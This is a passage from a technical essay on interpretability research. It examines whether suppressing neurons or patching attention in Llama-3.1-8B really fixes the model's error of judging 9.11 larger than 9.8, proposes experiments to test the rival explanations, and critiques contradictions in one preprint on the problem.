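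Choi and colleagues scored each description by how well it predicted when a neuron fires, so the scores do not measure the neuron's effect on the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) finds a similar gap in a method that describes an activation in a sentence and then rebuilds the activation from that sentence. Accurate rebuilding shows that the sentence identifies the activation. But sentences that disagree about what the activation does can allow equally accurate rebuilding, and only changing the activation would distinguish them.

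Ahmad and colleagues offer some direct evidence that a component's label can reveal little about its function. They selected components whose output vectors promote or suppress words such as "true", "lie" and "wrong", so they seemed likely to help the model judge whether a statement is true. In each model, only one or two of them carried that judgement. Some of the others had no effect on it, and some worked against it. These labels came from the words a component promotes, whereas Transluce's came from the text that activates a neuron, which is further removed from the answer.

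Labels also vary with the model that writes them. Neuronpedia lists two descriptions for a feature in layer 11 of the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described it as "lists and sequences", while OpenAI's o4-mini described it as responding to Bible-style verse references. A search for "Bible verses" would find the feature under the second label and probably miss it under the first. This is a sparse-autoencoder feature, not a neuron, but the same could happen with neurons in Transluce's database. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) addresses this kind of instability by resampling the data used to identify a neuron's concept and reporting a set of possible concepts, with a statistical guarantee about how likely the set is to include the true one.

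A correct label can still give the wrong idea of a neuron's role. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers corrected each other most often on tokens whose meaning depends on context, including numbers and dates. Some of these tokens probably come from the fixed date line at the start of Llama's chats, so the pattern may be partly an artefact. The researchers propose that a layer produces several readings of a token and that the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones. For the token 11, the readings might include a verse, a day and eleven hundredths. A neuron for verses could then fire strongly on "9.11" just before the model discards that reading. Patrawala and colleagues say they did not test this hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats descriptions as hypotheses that need validation, and by that standard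 "Bible verses" is still a hypothesis about these neurons.

### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

The simplest experiment is to repeat Transluce's test on a balanced set, with equal numbers of pairs in which the shorter number is larger, like 9.8 and 9.11, and pairs in which the longer number is larger, like 9.6 and 9.75, along with pairs of equal length. If accuracy rose on the first kind and fell by a similar amount on the second, suppressing the neurons would have biased the model towards choosing shorter numbers. If accuracy rose on the first kind and held steady on the others, further tests would still be needed to distinguish the rival explanations.

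Pairs such as 250.8 and 250.11 would help test whether the model errs because it reads the numbers as verses or dates. The Bible has no chapter 250 and no calendar has a 250th month, so a model that errs for that reason should do much better on these pairs. A model that compares the final tokens as whole numbers should do just as badly as before. Software versions can have such numbers, so errors on these pairs would also be compatible with neurons that serve numbering in general.

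To test for distraction, researchers could draw many sets of 500 neurons that match the Bible-verse neurons in activity on the numerals but not in subject. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ran a similar test on attention heads in GPT-2. It selected five heads on one part of the data, measured their effect on another part, and compared that effect with those of 1,000 random draws and 1,000 draws matched by layer. The five heads had a clearly larger effect than either group, but the evidence that they were specific to the task was weak. If the matched sets in the decimal experiment raised accuracy as much as the Bible-verse neurons did, the subject of the neurons would be irrelevant.

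If the claim about verses is right, researchers should also be able to cause the error. They could record the suspect neurons' activations on a Bible passage and patch them in while the model answers a decimal question it normally gets right. If the model then answered 9.11, they could repeat the test with activations from a passage about software versions. An error after only the Bible passage would support the claim about verses, whereas errors after both would suggest that the neurons handle numbering more generally. Researchers could also use activations from a passage with no numbers to check whether any strong disturbance causes the error.

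All of these experiments would be more convincing if they used several replacement values instead of only zero, including each neuron's average on ordinary decimal questions and a few values between that average and its usual value. A gain that grows steadily within the normal range would be hard to attribute to an abnormal input. For the questions the model still gets wrong, researchers could keep the Bible-verse neurons suppressed and search again for the components that now push the answer towards 9.11.

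## Errors where the model has the ability but does not use it

The third premise of the argument for repair is that once researchers suppress the neurons behind an error, the model will answer using an ability it already has. If Llama-3.1-8B can order decimals but something else overrides that ability, suppression could let the model use it. If the model cannot order decimals, the rise in accuracy from 55% to 76% in Transluce's experiment needs another explanation.

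Here, a model has an ability if its existing weights compute the right answers to a class of questions in at least some setting, more often than a shortcut would. A shortcut is a rule, such as "always choose the shorter number" when comparing decimals, that gives many right answers without using their values. An error is isolated if the model has the ability but something prevents that ability from determining the answer. In some reasoning errors, for example, a faulty mechanism overrides a sound one. If the model lacks the ability, it needs further training or a tool such as a calculator.

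### Why suppression cannot supply an ability

Suppressing neurons only removes their contributions from the residual stream, and later layers can respond only with computations their weights already contain. Suppression can therefore change the relative strength of existing influences on the answer but cannot create a new one.

The table shows this for two invented models. Positive values push the model towards the larger decimal, negative values push it towards the smaller one, and the pushes add up. Model A has a working decimal computation and model B has none. Both have a whole-number habit and a slight lean towards shorter numbers.

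| Model and pair | Decimal computation | Whole-number habit | Lean to the shorter number | Total | Total without the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 9.8 and 9.11 | +2 | −3 | +0.5 | −0.5 (wrong) | +2.5 (right) |
| A, 9.6 and 9.75 | +2 | +3 | −0.5 | +4.5 (right) | +1.5 (right) |
| B, 9.8 and 9.11 | 0 | −3 | +0.5 | −2.5 (wrong) | +0.5 (right) |
| B, 9.6 and 9.75 | 0 | +3 | −0.5 | +2.5 (right) | −0.5 (wrong) |

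Suppression seems to repair both models when they compare 9.8 and 9.11, but only model A still answers correctly on 9.6 and 9.75. In model B, suppression exposed a bias that happens to give the right answer for the first pair.

### Tests for an unused ability

The easiest test for an unused ability is to ask the same question in other words. If the model answers correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, as Sandoval found with comparisons of 9.8 and 9.11, then it can produce the right answer at least once. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) notes that a model may have to treat the same digits, such as 911, as a number in one context and as a string of characters in another, so wording may well matter with numbers. The study asked six models to judge how similar pairs of numbers were and found signs of both treatments. But a right answer to a single question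 could come from luck, a shortcut or memory. Ni cites work in which changing only the numbers in a maths problem lowered accuracy significantly, which suggests that models rely partly on memorised solutions. A rewording test therefore needs many pairs of numbers, including some in which the longer number is larger.

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the right answer from the model's activations. If *h* is the residual stream at the last token of the question, a common form of probe estimates the probability that the first number is larger as

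*P* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets *w* and *b* on questions with known answers, and the researchers then test the probe on new ones. A probe that succeeds where the model's own answers fail shows that the activations contain enough information to settle the question.

Patching in activations from a run that ends in the right answer gives stronger evidence, because it changes what the model does. Since both runs use the same weights, a corrected answer shows that the model can produce whatever the patch supplied. But the patch may supply the finished answer. Sandoval's two runs contained the same numbers in the same order, so his patch could have restored a working comparison or merely carried over "choose the first number". Patching in activations from a question whose larger number comes second would distinguish these possibilities.

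A large gain after a little fine-tuning is weaker evidence that a model already had an ability, because the training may have taught it. *Number Cookbook* found that ordinary fine-tuning improved models on many number tasks but not all. The tasks that did not improve are better candidates for missing abilities, but the gains on the others could come from either existing abilities or newly learned ones.

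### Numbers written in two notations

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* provides the clearest evidence that models can have numerical information they fail to use. Yuchi, Du and Eisner asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", with one number in scientific notation and the other in ordinary notation. The prompt included one worked example to show the format. They then trained probes on 8,000 similar questions and tested the probes and the models' own answers on 1,600 others.

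The table gives the share of correct answers, in percent, for seven open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Guessing would score 50. The average for the probes is calculated from the seven values.

| Model | Model's answer | Probe | Answer after fine-tuning | Answer after fine-tuning with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.81 | 95.62 | 86.69 | 89.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.19 | 97.38 | 84.06 | 95.19 |
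| Llama-2-7B | 50.81 | 98.44 | 94.44 | 94.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.06 | 94.81 | 96.44 | 95.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.00 | 96.44 | 95.69 | 99.31 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.44 | 93.50 | 87.75 | 90.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00 | 98.88 | 96.19 | 99.00 |
| Average | 57.33 | 96.44 | 91.61 | 94.83 |

In Transluce's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered about 881 of the 1,600 questions correctly, while a probe on its activations got about 1,517. At least some of the shortfall came from copying the position of the answer in the worked example, a habit unrelated to the numbers themselves. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama-2-7B switched to the other position as well. Adding up to five examples, with the answer alternating between positions, removed this bias in three of the four models that leaned towards one position. It also raised accuracy in every model without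 changing the weights. However, the small models still did no better than guessing when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other, so the examples recovered only part of what the probes could read.

A probe can compute which of two numbers is larger even if the model never compared them. Yuchi and colleagues found that the activations encode the logarithm of each number's size along a linear direction, so a probe can subtract log *b* from log *a* to find the larger number. To check for this, they used separate probes to estimate the two sizes and then compared the estimates. This method did no better than guessing when the numbers were within about 15% of each other, while probes trained directly on the comparison did much better in four of the seven models. The researchers presume that those four models make the comparison internally. In the other three, the probe may have made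 it.

A model may make a comparison but be unable to use it. Yuchi and colleagues write, "Probing reveals representation, not usage." They did not change activations during a run to test whether the model's answers changed too. They also found that a model's accuracy tracked how well probes worked in its first three layers, although the probes worked best in much later layers. They suggest that the accurate information may arrive too late for the remaining layers to turn it into an answer. If so, suppressing a competing neuron would not help, because the information still would not reach the output.

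Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones fixed, raised average accuracy from 57.33% to 91.61%, removing about four-fifths of the errors. The extra weights changed only how the attention heads choose tokens and what they copy from them. The neurons kept their old weights, so the gain could have come from bringing existing information to places where those neurons could use it. That would suggest the model had an ability it wasn't using, but training on 8,000 examples over three passes is also enough to teach a model something new.

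The last column shows results when the probe's error is added to the training loss with a weight of 0.02. This trains the model to make the comparison easier to read from its activations as well as to answer correctly. It raised the average to 94.83%, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly worse. Where it helped a lot, as in Mistral-7B, the errors had probably come from both poor internal information and poor use of it.

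These results apply only partly to 9.8 and 9.11. Yuchi and colleagues report in a footnote that the models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the decimal error. A likely reason is how the researchers made their decimals. They added up to four random digits after the point to numbers of at least two digits, as in 570.23 and 871.6, so the digits before the point nearly always decided the comparison. If the same-notation questions used such decimals, the models would rarely have needed to compare the digits after the point.

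### How a model compares two whole numbers

To tell whether a model uses its numerical information, researchers have to trace its computation. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) did so for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. The prompt gave one example and then "The maximum of *y*₁ and *y*₂ is", where *y*₁ and *y*₂ were two-digit whole numbers. The model answered all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers correctly, so they were tracing a computation that works. It has four main steps.

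1. By layer 13, the residual stream at each number encodes its size along a single direction. Moving along the direction corresponds roughly to a change in the number's logarithm.

2. One attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. The stream there now contains both sizes, as the sum *v*₁*f*₁(*y*₁) + *v*₂*f*₂(*y*₂), where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are nearly perpendicular directions and *f*₁ and *f*₂ grow with the numbers.

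3. Neurons in layer 14 make local comparisons. Some respond when the second number is larger, but only if both fall within a certain range, and others mark out the range.

4. Neurons in layer 15 combine these results. They are positive whenever the second number is larger and negative otherwise, whatever the size of the numbers. Together they write the outcome along one direction, from which later layers produce the answer.

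Hindupur and colleagues tested these steps by patching. In one case they saved activations while the model compared 99 and 61, then patched the direction for the first number into a run on 12 and 61. The model answered 12. The patch had made it treat the first number as the larger, so it gave the number in that position. The model therefore computes which position holds the maximum. This is why a patch between two runs on identical questions, like Sandoval's, reveals so little about whether the model has compared anything. Patching this one direction out of 3,584 changed the answer as predicted in 94% of tests on new pairs.

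Hindupur and colleagues found the important neurons with the same kind of gradient estimate that Monitor uses. Of the 37,888 neurons in layers 14 and 15, they took the 20 with the largest estimated effect when the first number changed and the 20 with the largest estimated effect when the second number changed. Twelve neurons were on both lists, six in each layer. Holding those twelve at their old values significantly weakened the effect of patching the two number directions. A working skill can therefore depend heavily on a small group of neurons. But they claim only that the parts they found are enough to change the answer. The model might still answer correctly without them, using other parts.

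Step 2 also affects how to interpret the probes. Once the sum is in place, a straight line separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is, before any neuron has compared them. A successful probe at that point would show only that the model had combined the two sizes.

Hindupur and colleagues did not test decimals, but their result suggests what could go wrong with 9.8 and 9.11. A comparison mechanism of this kind could be working correctly but receiving 8 and 11 instead of 0.8 and 0.11, which would fit Qwen2.5-7B's written reasoning that 11 is greater than 8. A repair would then have to target whatever prepares the numbers for comparison. If the model has a way to convert the digits after the point into a decimal value, suppression might let it take over. Otherwise, the comparison mechanism will only receive whole numbers.

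### Digits and their places

Whether the model can make that conversion depends partly on how it represents the digits. Levy and Geva trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to recover whole numbers up to 2,000. A probe for the complete value was right less than 1% of the time. Probes for the separate digits worked far better. Each had to place a digit *d* on a circle, at the point

(cos(2π*d*/10), sin(2π*d*/10))

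so that consecutive digits are 36 degrees apart and 9 is next to 0. Reading every digit in this way recovered the whole number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over the layers from the third on.

Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama uses these circles. They gave it questions of the form "375 + 0 =" and, in layer 3, moved one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle, which changes the digit by five. Doing this to the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, though about half of its answers were close. A random number would match the target 0.1% of the time, so the model does use the circles, but it probably also has other information about the number. Levy and Geva acknowledge this possibility and note that some information may have moved on before layer 3.

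The pattern is probably not limited to two models. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* that different families of models encode numbers with equivalent wave-like patterns, and that these representations are largely interchangeable.

For 9.8 and 9.11, this means that Llama has the digits it needs, but they come with misleading places.

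| Token after the point | Places as a whole number | Places as a decimal |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 units | 8 tenths, 0 hundredths |
| 11 | 1 ten and 1 unit | 1 tenth, 1 hundredth |

Comparing decimals means lining up the digits from the left, so comparing .8 with .11 starts with the 8 and the first 1. Comparing whole numbers means lining them up from the right, which leaves 11 with an extra digit in front of the 8. Sandoval considers the digit-by-digit representation a cause of errors like treating .11 as larger than .8. But people also compare decimals digit by digit, and they get the right answer by starting from the left. The representation allows either alignment, and Levy and Geva left fractions to future work, so their experiments don't show which alignment the model can use.

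*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) suggests that the correct alignment may be harder for models. Cacioli measured distances between the activations for whole numbers in six models. If only size mattered, the distance between two numbers should follow the difference in their logarithms. Adding a fixed extra distance whenever one number had one digit and the other had two gave a better fit in every layer he compared. The improvement was small in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the best correlation rose from 0.921 to 0.940, and there was no such jump at 15, where the number of digits stays the same. Llama stores 8 and 11 as one token each, so the number of tokens cannot explain the jump. All of Transluce's 1,280 questions compared a one-digit ending with a two-digit one. If the jump also occurs after a decimal point, which Cacioli did not test, the model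 would represent endings such as 8 and 11 as further apart than their sizes as whole numbers predict.

*MoMaTune* (2026) measured how much more strongly a model's internal state responds to the leading digits of a decimal than to later ones, using seven models that it did not train for the task. When the inputs differed by a factor of 1,000, the models' responses differed by a factor of only 1.12 to 2.14. This held for models that split numbers into single digits and for those that, like Llama, use groups of up to three. The measure is indirect, but if it is right, these models give too little weight to the digits that matter most, and suppression would not change that.

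### Whether the decimal error is isolated

The best evidence for an unused ability is that the model can answer 9.8 in one wording, and that Sandoval could restore that answer by patching. Both results come from a single pair of numbers. The same patch never worked on 10.9 and 10.11, where the plain wording had given no clear answer either, so he had no reliably correct run to patch from. The model did not make the error on his three other pairs in either wording, but a bias towards shorter numbers would also have produced the right answers.

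Transluce's baseline of 55% supports the same conclusion but does not prove it. The model answers many questions using something other than the whole-number rule, which could be decimal value, a preference for shorter numbers, or a mixture that changes from question to question. With the Bible-verse neurons suppressed, the model reached 76%, still far below the 92% to 97% that Llama 3 8B reached on whole numbers. If suppression had fully uncovered an existing ability, the model's score should be closer to that level.

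The results on mixed notation make it plausible that Llama-3.1-8B has an ability it does not use, because the model had information about relative size that its answers did not reflect. They don't make this likely for decimals, where the missing step may be reading place values, which the mixed-notation questions hardly tested. It is reasonable to think that the model sometimes computes the order of decimals, but too early to conclude that it can do so for the whole class of questions.

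A probe on decimals would narrow this down with little effort. Researchers could train it on pairs with some whole-number parts and test it on pairs with others, with both sets including many pairs like 9.8 and 9.11 and many like 9.6 and 9.75. They could then repeat the test on questions about software versions. If the probe followed decimal order on the first questions and version order on the second, it would be detecting something that depends on what the digits stand for. If it did no better than guessing on pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, there would probably be no unused ability for neuron suppression to uncover, and further training would be the more promising remedy.

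## Whether to repair neurons, features or attention heads

Even if Llama-3.1-8B can order decimals correctly, researchers still have to choose which part of the model to change. Transluce switched off neurons. Sandoval could not repair the error in the same model by changing neurons, but reported a perfect repair from replacing the attention output in one layer. Each choice depends on an assumption about where the model stores a concept such as "Bible verse" or "decimal value".

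| Part | Number in Llama-3.1-8B | What a repair at this level assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | 458,752 | One neuron handles the faulty concept and little else |
| Group of neurons | Any selection | Many neurons share the faulty concept and do little else |
| Feature | 32,768 for each layer in a common set of autoencoders | The concept has its own direction, even if its neurons also serve other concepts |
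| Attention head | 1,024 | The fault lies in what the model copies from one token to another |
| Whole layer | 32 | The model can use a layer's entire output from a different prompt |

### Neurons and features

Changing a single neuron can change a model's answer. Arora and colleagues gave the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they used attribution to identify 257 neurons, then chose 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. They then varied the activation of one layer 23 neuron from the group for saying a capital between zero and twice its usual value. For most of the 50 questions, this could switch the answer from the capital to the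 state, for example from Austin to Texas.

However, these experiments turned right answers into wrong ones. That is easier than repairing a wrong answer, because a computation fails if any step it depends on fails.

Suppressing a neuron removes everything it contributes, including the useful parts. Suppose a neuron with activation *a* adds *a* × *v* to the residual stream, with *v* = 0.6*d*₁ + 0.8*d*₂, where *d*₁ is a direction for Bible verses and *d*₂ a direction for numbered lists. At an activation of 5, it adds 3*d*₁ + 4*d*₂. Setting the activation to zero removes both terms. A feature-level repair can subtract 3*d*₁ and leave 4*d*₂ in place. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a study of steering models towards particular languages, gives this as its reason for preferring features.

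The advantage depends on how well the autoencoder has found the directions. Arora and colleagues point out that one concept can be split among several features, and that a general feature can fail to activate where a more specific one activates instead. In their experiments on verbs, neurons explained the model's behaviour as compactly as features did, but only when the researchers measured activations inside the MLP, as Transluce does. When they used the entries of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream, they needed about 100 times as many parts.

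*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of locating concepts in several models, including Llama-3.1-8B. One test used carrying in addition, which 17 + 25 requires and 30 + 47 does not. If researchers have found the part of the model that represents the carry, copying that part's value from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama-3.1-8B's output matched such predictions.

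| Method | Best layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Directions trained on examples of the concept | 65 | 54 |
| Selected entries of the activation vector | 58 | 47 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 55 | 38 |

In Mueller and colleagues' tests on the residual stream, autoencoder features did no better than raw entries of the vector, and trained directions did best. But researchers have to specify a concept before they can train a direction for it, which is harder when they don't know what causes an error. Mueller and colleagues call any entry of a hidden vector a neuron, so their result doesn't directly compare features with the MLP neurons that Transluce suppressed. They also left out every question that the model answered wrongly.

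Other results leave the question open. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods that allow for nonlinear representations. If a concept does not lie along a single direction, subtracting one direction will remove only part of it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines for steering. Features also have the same problem with labels as neurons, according to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026).

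### Heads and layers

Attention heads are a good target for repair when the last token receives the wrong information about earlier ones. Some heads have stable, specialised functions. In two Qwen3 models, *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) found that only a small subset of heads, mostly in later layers, retrieved distant information well, and that the same heads did so across different documents. But testing heads by removing them one at a time can understate their importance, because later parts of the model partly compensate for a missing head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* describes this compensation as imperfect and noisy.

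An error may also involve both neurons and attention heads. Rai, Miller and colleagues (2025) found in *Failure by Interference* that heads and neurons each make their own predictions, and that faulty ones can outweigh sound ones. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) therefore changes a small set of neurons while modelling their interactions across heads and layers.

Replacing a whole layer's output requires the least guessing about where the fault is, but it also replaces everything else the layer passes on. Sandoval tried all of these approaches on the decimal error except suppressing features.

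### Sandoval's experiments

Sandoval published his study as a sole-author preprint in August 2025. In his tests, the plain wording never produced the error, the "Q: … A:" form always did, and the model's official chat format did in 95% of runs.

Sandoval then looked for where the correct and incorrect runs diverge. He used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. At layer 25, the top prediction with the plain wording was the token 9, at 22.2%. With the question-and-answer form, 9 had a probability of only 0.3%, and the top prediction was "both", at 36.5%. Sandoval concludes that the error becomes irreversible at this layer. But 9.8 and 9.11 both begin with the token 9, so a high score for 9 shows only that the model is about to name a number.

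His whole-layer patches in layers 20 to 30 produced only fragments such as "://" and "php", and he infers from this that the two wordings put the model into incompatible states. That doesn't follow, because later layers work only from the residual stream. If the patch had replaced the whole stream at every token, the rest of the model would have repeated the correct run and started to give the answer 9.8.

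The nonsense therefore probably came from how he made the replacement. He matched tokens by their position from the start of the prompt and patched only the positions that both prompts had. The "Q:" at the start of one prompt pushes all its later words back, so the patch would have written information about one token onto another. Reapplying the saved values as the model generated each new token could have caused similar damage.

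Sandoval also tried to repair the error through eight neurons in layers 7 to 15, which he called the hijacker circuit. He chose the neurons whose activation on the last token of the prompt rose most between a prompt that worked and the chat format. He set all eight to a fixed value, going from 0 down to −5 in steps of 0.25, and generated 20 answers at each step. He reports no value that repaired the error. He then tried steering, using the formula

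new activation = activation in the wrong run + *α* × (activation in the correct run − activation in the wrong run)

with *α* from 0 to 10. At *α* = 1, this gives each neuron its value from the correct run, and higher values push it further in that direction. This also failed. He concluded that the neurons causing the error were the same ones the model needed for correct comparisons.

Sandoval reports that only the patch of the attention output in layer 10 corrected the error, and that it did so in all 1,000 runs. The same patch left the error in place or gave ambiguous answers in layers 6 to 9, and left the error in place in layers 11 to 28. Patching only the MLP output of layer 10 had no effect.

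He next tested subsets of the 32 heads in layer 10, numbered 0 to 31. He claims that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads repair the error completely, that any seven fail completely, and that odd-numbered heads never help. In a separate experiment, he replaced varying shares of the attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each head reads from each token. The repair always worked when he replaced at least 60% of the pattern and never worked below that.

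Sandoval bases his explanation on features, comparing the 20 most active in the correct and wrong runs. The two runs shared 2 in layer 7, 16 in layer 10 and 12 in layer 25. He infers that the model represents the two wordings differently in early layers and similarly again in layer 10, where features for the question format become strong enough to override features for comparing numbers. Some format features were about 1.5 times as active in the wrong run.

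That account goes further than the evidence. He did not suppress any features, and he acknowledges that their descriptions are based on when they are active, not on causal tests. Layer 31 also had 16 shared features, so the overlap doesn't single out layer 10. His autoencoders came from the Llama Scope set, which Neuronpedia lists under the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. He studied the instruction-trained version, so the autoencoders may describe its activations less accurately.

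### Contradictions within the study

Several of Sandoval's statements conflict with one another.

| Subject | In one place | In another place |
|---|---|---|
| Heads needed in layer 10 | All 32, with no success from any subset | Any eight even-numbered heads |
| One even-numbered head alone | Repairs the error in 0% of runs | Repairs it in 100% of runs |
| What the patch replaced | The output of the attention heads | The attention weights |
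| Prompt that gives the right answer | The plain question followed by "Answer:" | The "Q: … A:" form |
| Features 25523 and 22441 | Features in layer 10 that detect the question format | Features in layer 13 that process numbers |
| Number pairs repaired | Four of five | One success, one failure and three pairs without the error |

The contradiction about single heads affects the main claim, because if one even-numbered head were enough, there would be no threshold at eight. The features pose a smaller problem. Each layer has its own autoencoder, so feature 25523 in layer 10 is unrelated to feature 25523 in layer 13.

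It also matters whether the patch replaced the heads' outputs or their attention weights. Outputs could have carried over a finished answer. Attention weights only determine which tokens the heads read, and the information about the numbers still comes from the wrong run. A repair through attention weights alone would therefore be better evidence that the model can compare the two decimals.

Sandoval's appendix lists the "Q: … A:" form as the prompt that works, but the main text says this form always fails. If he used it, he picked the eight neurons by comparing two wordings that both produce the error, so the differences between them don't help identify its cause. He may have copied the wrong prompt into the appendix.

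The claim of four successes in five comes from counting the three pairs without the error as successes. Sandoval suggests that the patch failed on 10.9 and 10.11 because the model tokenizes that pair differently. But Llama-3.1-8B has a single token for 10, as it does for 9, so it tokenizes both pairs the same way.

Sandoval set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always pick the most likely token, so his repeated runs on one prompt should all give the same answer. He nevertheless calculated his 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% as if 1,000 of these runs were independent.

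The zero temperature also makes some of his percentages hard to explain. A chat format that fails in 95% of identical runs would need some source of randomness that he doesn't mention. He also reports error rates such as 85% and 25% from ten runs each in a comparison of other models, although ten runs can only give multiples of 10%.

The tests on heads raise a similar doubt. He says he tested every combination of one to 16 heads, separately for the even-numbered and odd-numbered groups, with 50 runs each. That makes 131,070 combinations and about 6.5 million runs, one at a time. He says the study took four to five hours of computing time, which would require more than 360 runs per second.

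### Even-numbered heads and the threshold of eight

A special role for even-numbered heads would be very surprising, because the numbers are arbitrary labels. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping the weights of heads 4 and 5 wouldn't change what the model computes. Llama-3.1-8B does have one structure that follows the numbering, since each group of four consecutive heads shares some weights, but every group contains two even-numbered and two odd-numbered heads.

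Labels such as "layer 30, head 13" also don't carry over from one model to another. *LEMON* (2026) compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, on the same invented statement in a generated text. Attention measurements for heads with the same layer and head number were uncorrelated (*r* = 0.04). Head 13 in layer 30 had nearly the highest value in one model and a value near zero in the other.

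If 16 of the 32 heads in layer 10 handled number comparison, the probability that they would be exactly the even-numbered ones by chance is about one in 600 million. A mistake in the code, for example in how it divides the layer's output among the heads, is a more likely cause of such a pattern. Sandoval gives no reason for the pattern, and his own measurements don't fit it neatly, since the head whose attention differed most between the correct and wrong runs was number 27, an odd-numbered head.

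The sharp thresholds have a simpler explanation than the "discrete computational modes" he proposes. Suppose that replacing more of the attention pattern smoothly raises the score of 9.8 and lowers the score of 9.11. The model would keep answering 9.11 until the score of 9.8 became higher, and then the answer would change in all 50 runs at once. The success rate would jump from 0% to 100% even though nothing inside the model had changed abruptly. Plotting the scores would show whether the change was gradual.

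This can't explain why every set of eight heads succeeds and every set of seven fails. Sandoval's explanation is that a correct comparison needs five particular features, that each even-numbered head contributes to two or three of them, and that only eight heads guarantee all five. But if every set of eight heads supplies a given feature, at most seven of the 16 heads can lack it, so at most one set of seven can consist entirely of heads that lack it. With five features, at most five sets of seven could fail, but he says that all 11,440 did.

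Other researchers could easily check the claim about even-numbered heads by relabelling the heads or repeating the test on new number pairs. Researchers have done a similar check on *Competition of Mechanisms*, a paper about how models choose between a known fact and a false statement in the prompt. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* reproduced its findings about specialised heads in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, then repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

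No such check of the decimal study seems to exist. As of April 2026, Sandoval had not revised the preprint. Its reproducibility statement still contains placeholders, and he describes a control experiment on eight random neurons without giving the results. His university nevertheless announced the finding in NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, adding claims of a "60% accuracy improvement" and no effect on overall performance. Sandoval measured neither, and the 60% may come from his threshold for replacing attention patterns.

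The basic observation is still credible, since anyone can run the two wordings and compare the answers. It is plausible that patching layer 10 switches the answer for this one pair, though the misaligned tokens make it unclear what the patch carried over. The claims about even-numbered heads and the threshold of eight are not credible without a replication.

### Why 500 neurons helped and eight did not

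Transluce raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on its set of questions by changing 500 neurons, while Sandoval changed eight neurons and saw no effect. The most obvious difference is the number of neurons, since eight are less than 0.002% of the model's total. If many neurons each contribute a little to the error, changing eight of them will rarely change the answer.

The selection method probably mattered more. Sandoval chose neurons by how much their activation differed between two prompts, which favours neurons that respond to the format. He also measured the difference on the last token, but a neuron that represents 9.11 as a verse would probably respond on the numerals. Activation is also a poorer guide than attribution to which neurons affect the answer, a distinction that *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) makes in its title. Arora and colleagues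 used attribution to find their neuron for state capitals.

Transluce also chose its 500 neurons without using attribution. But its search for "Bible verses" found neurons with a shared subject, and a large enough group of them could include some that affected the answer.

The eight neurons also barely differed between the two runs, so steering could change them only slightly. One had a difference of 0.064, so even *α* = 10 would have moved it by only 0.64. Sandoval calls this difference meaningful but dismisses another neuron's larger difference, 0.113, as too small to be effective. Such small changes could also fail if the neurons had little to do with the error, so their failure doesn't show that the neurons are "irremediably entangled", as he puts it. It is also unclear which neurons he changed, because two of the three named in his chart of the suppression experiment are missing from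 his list of neurons that fire on "9.11".

Finally, the two studies measured success differently. Transluce counted correct answers to 1,280 questions, so it could detect a repair that worked on some of them. Sandoval tested one question with a single possible answer in each condition, so a change that moved the model most of the way from 9.11 to 9.8 would have counted as a complete failure. On Transluce's measure, however, a change that merely pushed the model towards shorter numbers would have counted as a success.

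A fair comparison would test neurons, features and attention heads on the same balanced set of decimal pairs. Researchers could rank them by attribution on half of the pairs, change the highest-ranked ones, and measure accuracy on the other half. They should use prompts of equal length, so that the tokens line up, and take replacement values from matched questions that the model answers correctly. They should also record the scores of both answers, because the printed answer alone would not show a partial repair. If changing a few neurons worked as well as changing the whole attention output of layer 10, that would favour repairing neurons, since the smaller change leaves more of the model as it was.

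## How far a repair holds and what else it changes

Transluce changed 500 neurons and Sandoval changed one layer's attention output, and both reported better answers about decimals. The value of either repair depends on how well it works on questions they didn't test, and on whether the model still does everything else as well as before.

### Four ranges

The table lists four ranges over which a repair can hold, from other pairs of numbers to other models, with a sample test for each and what the two studies covered.

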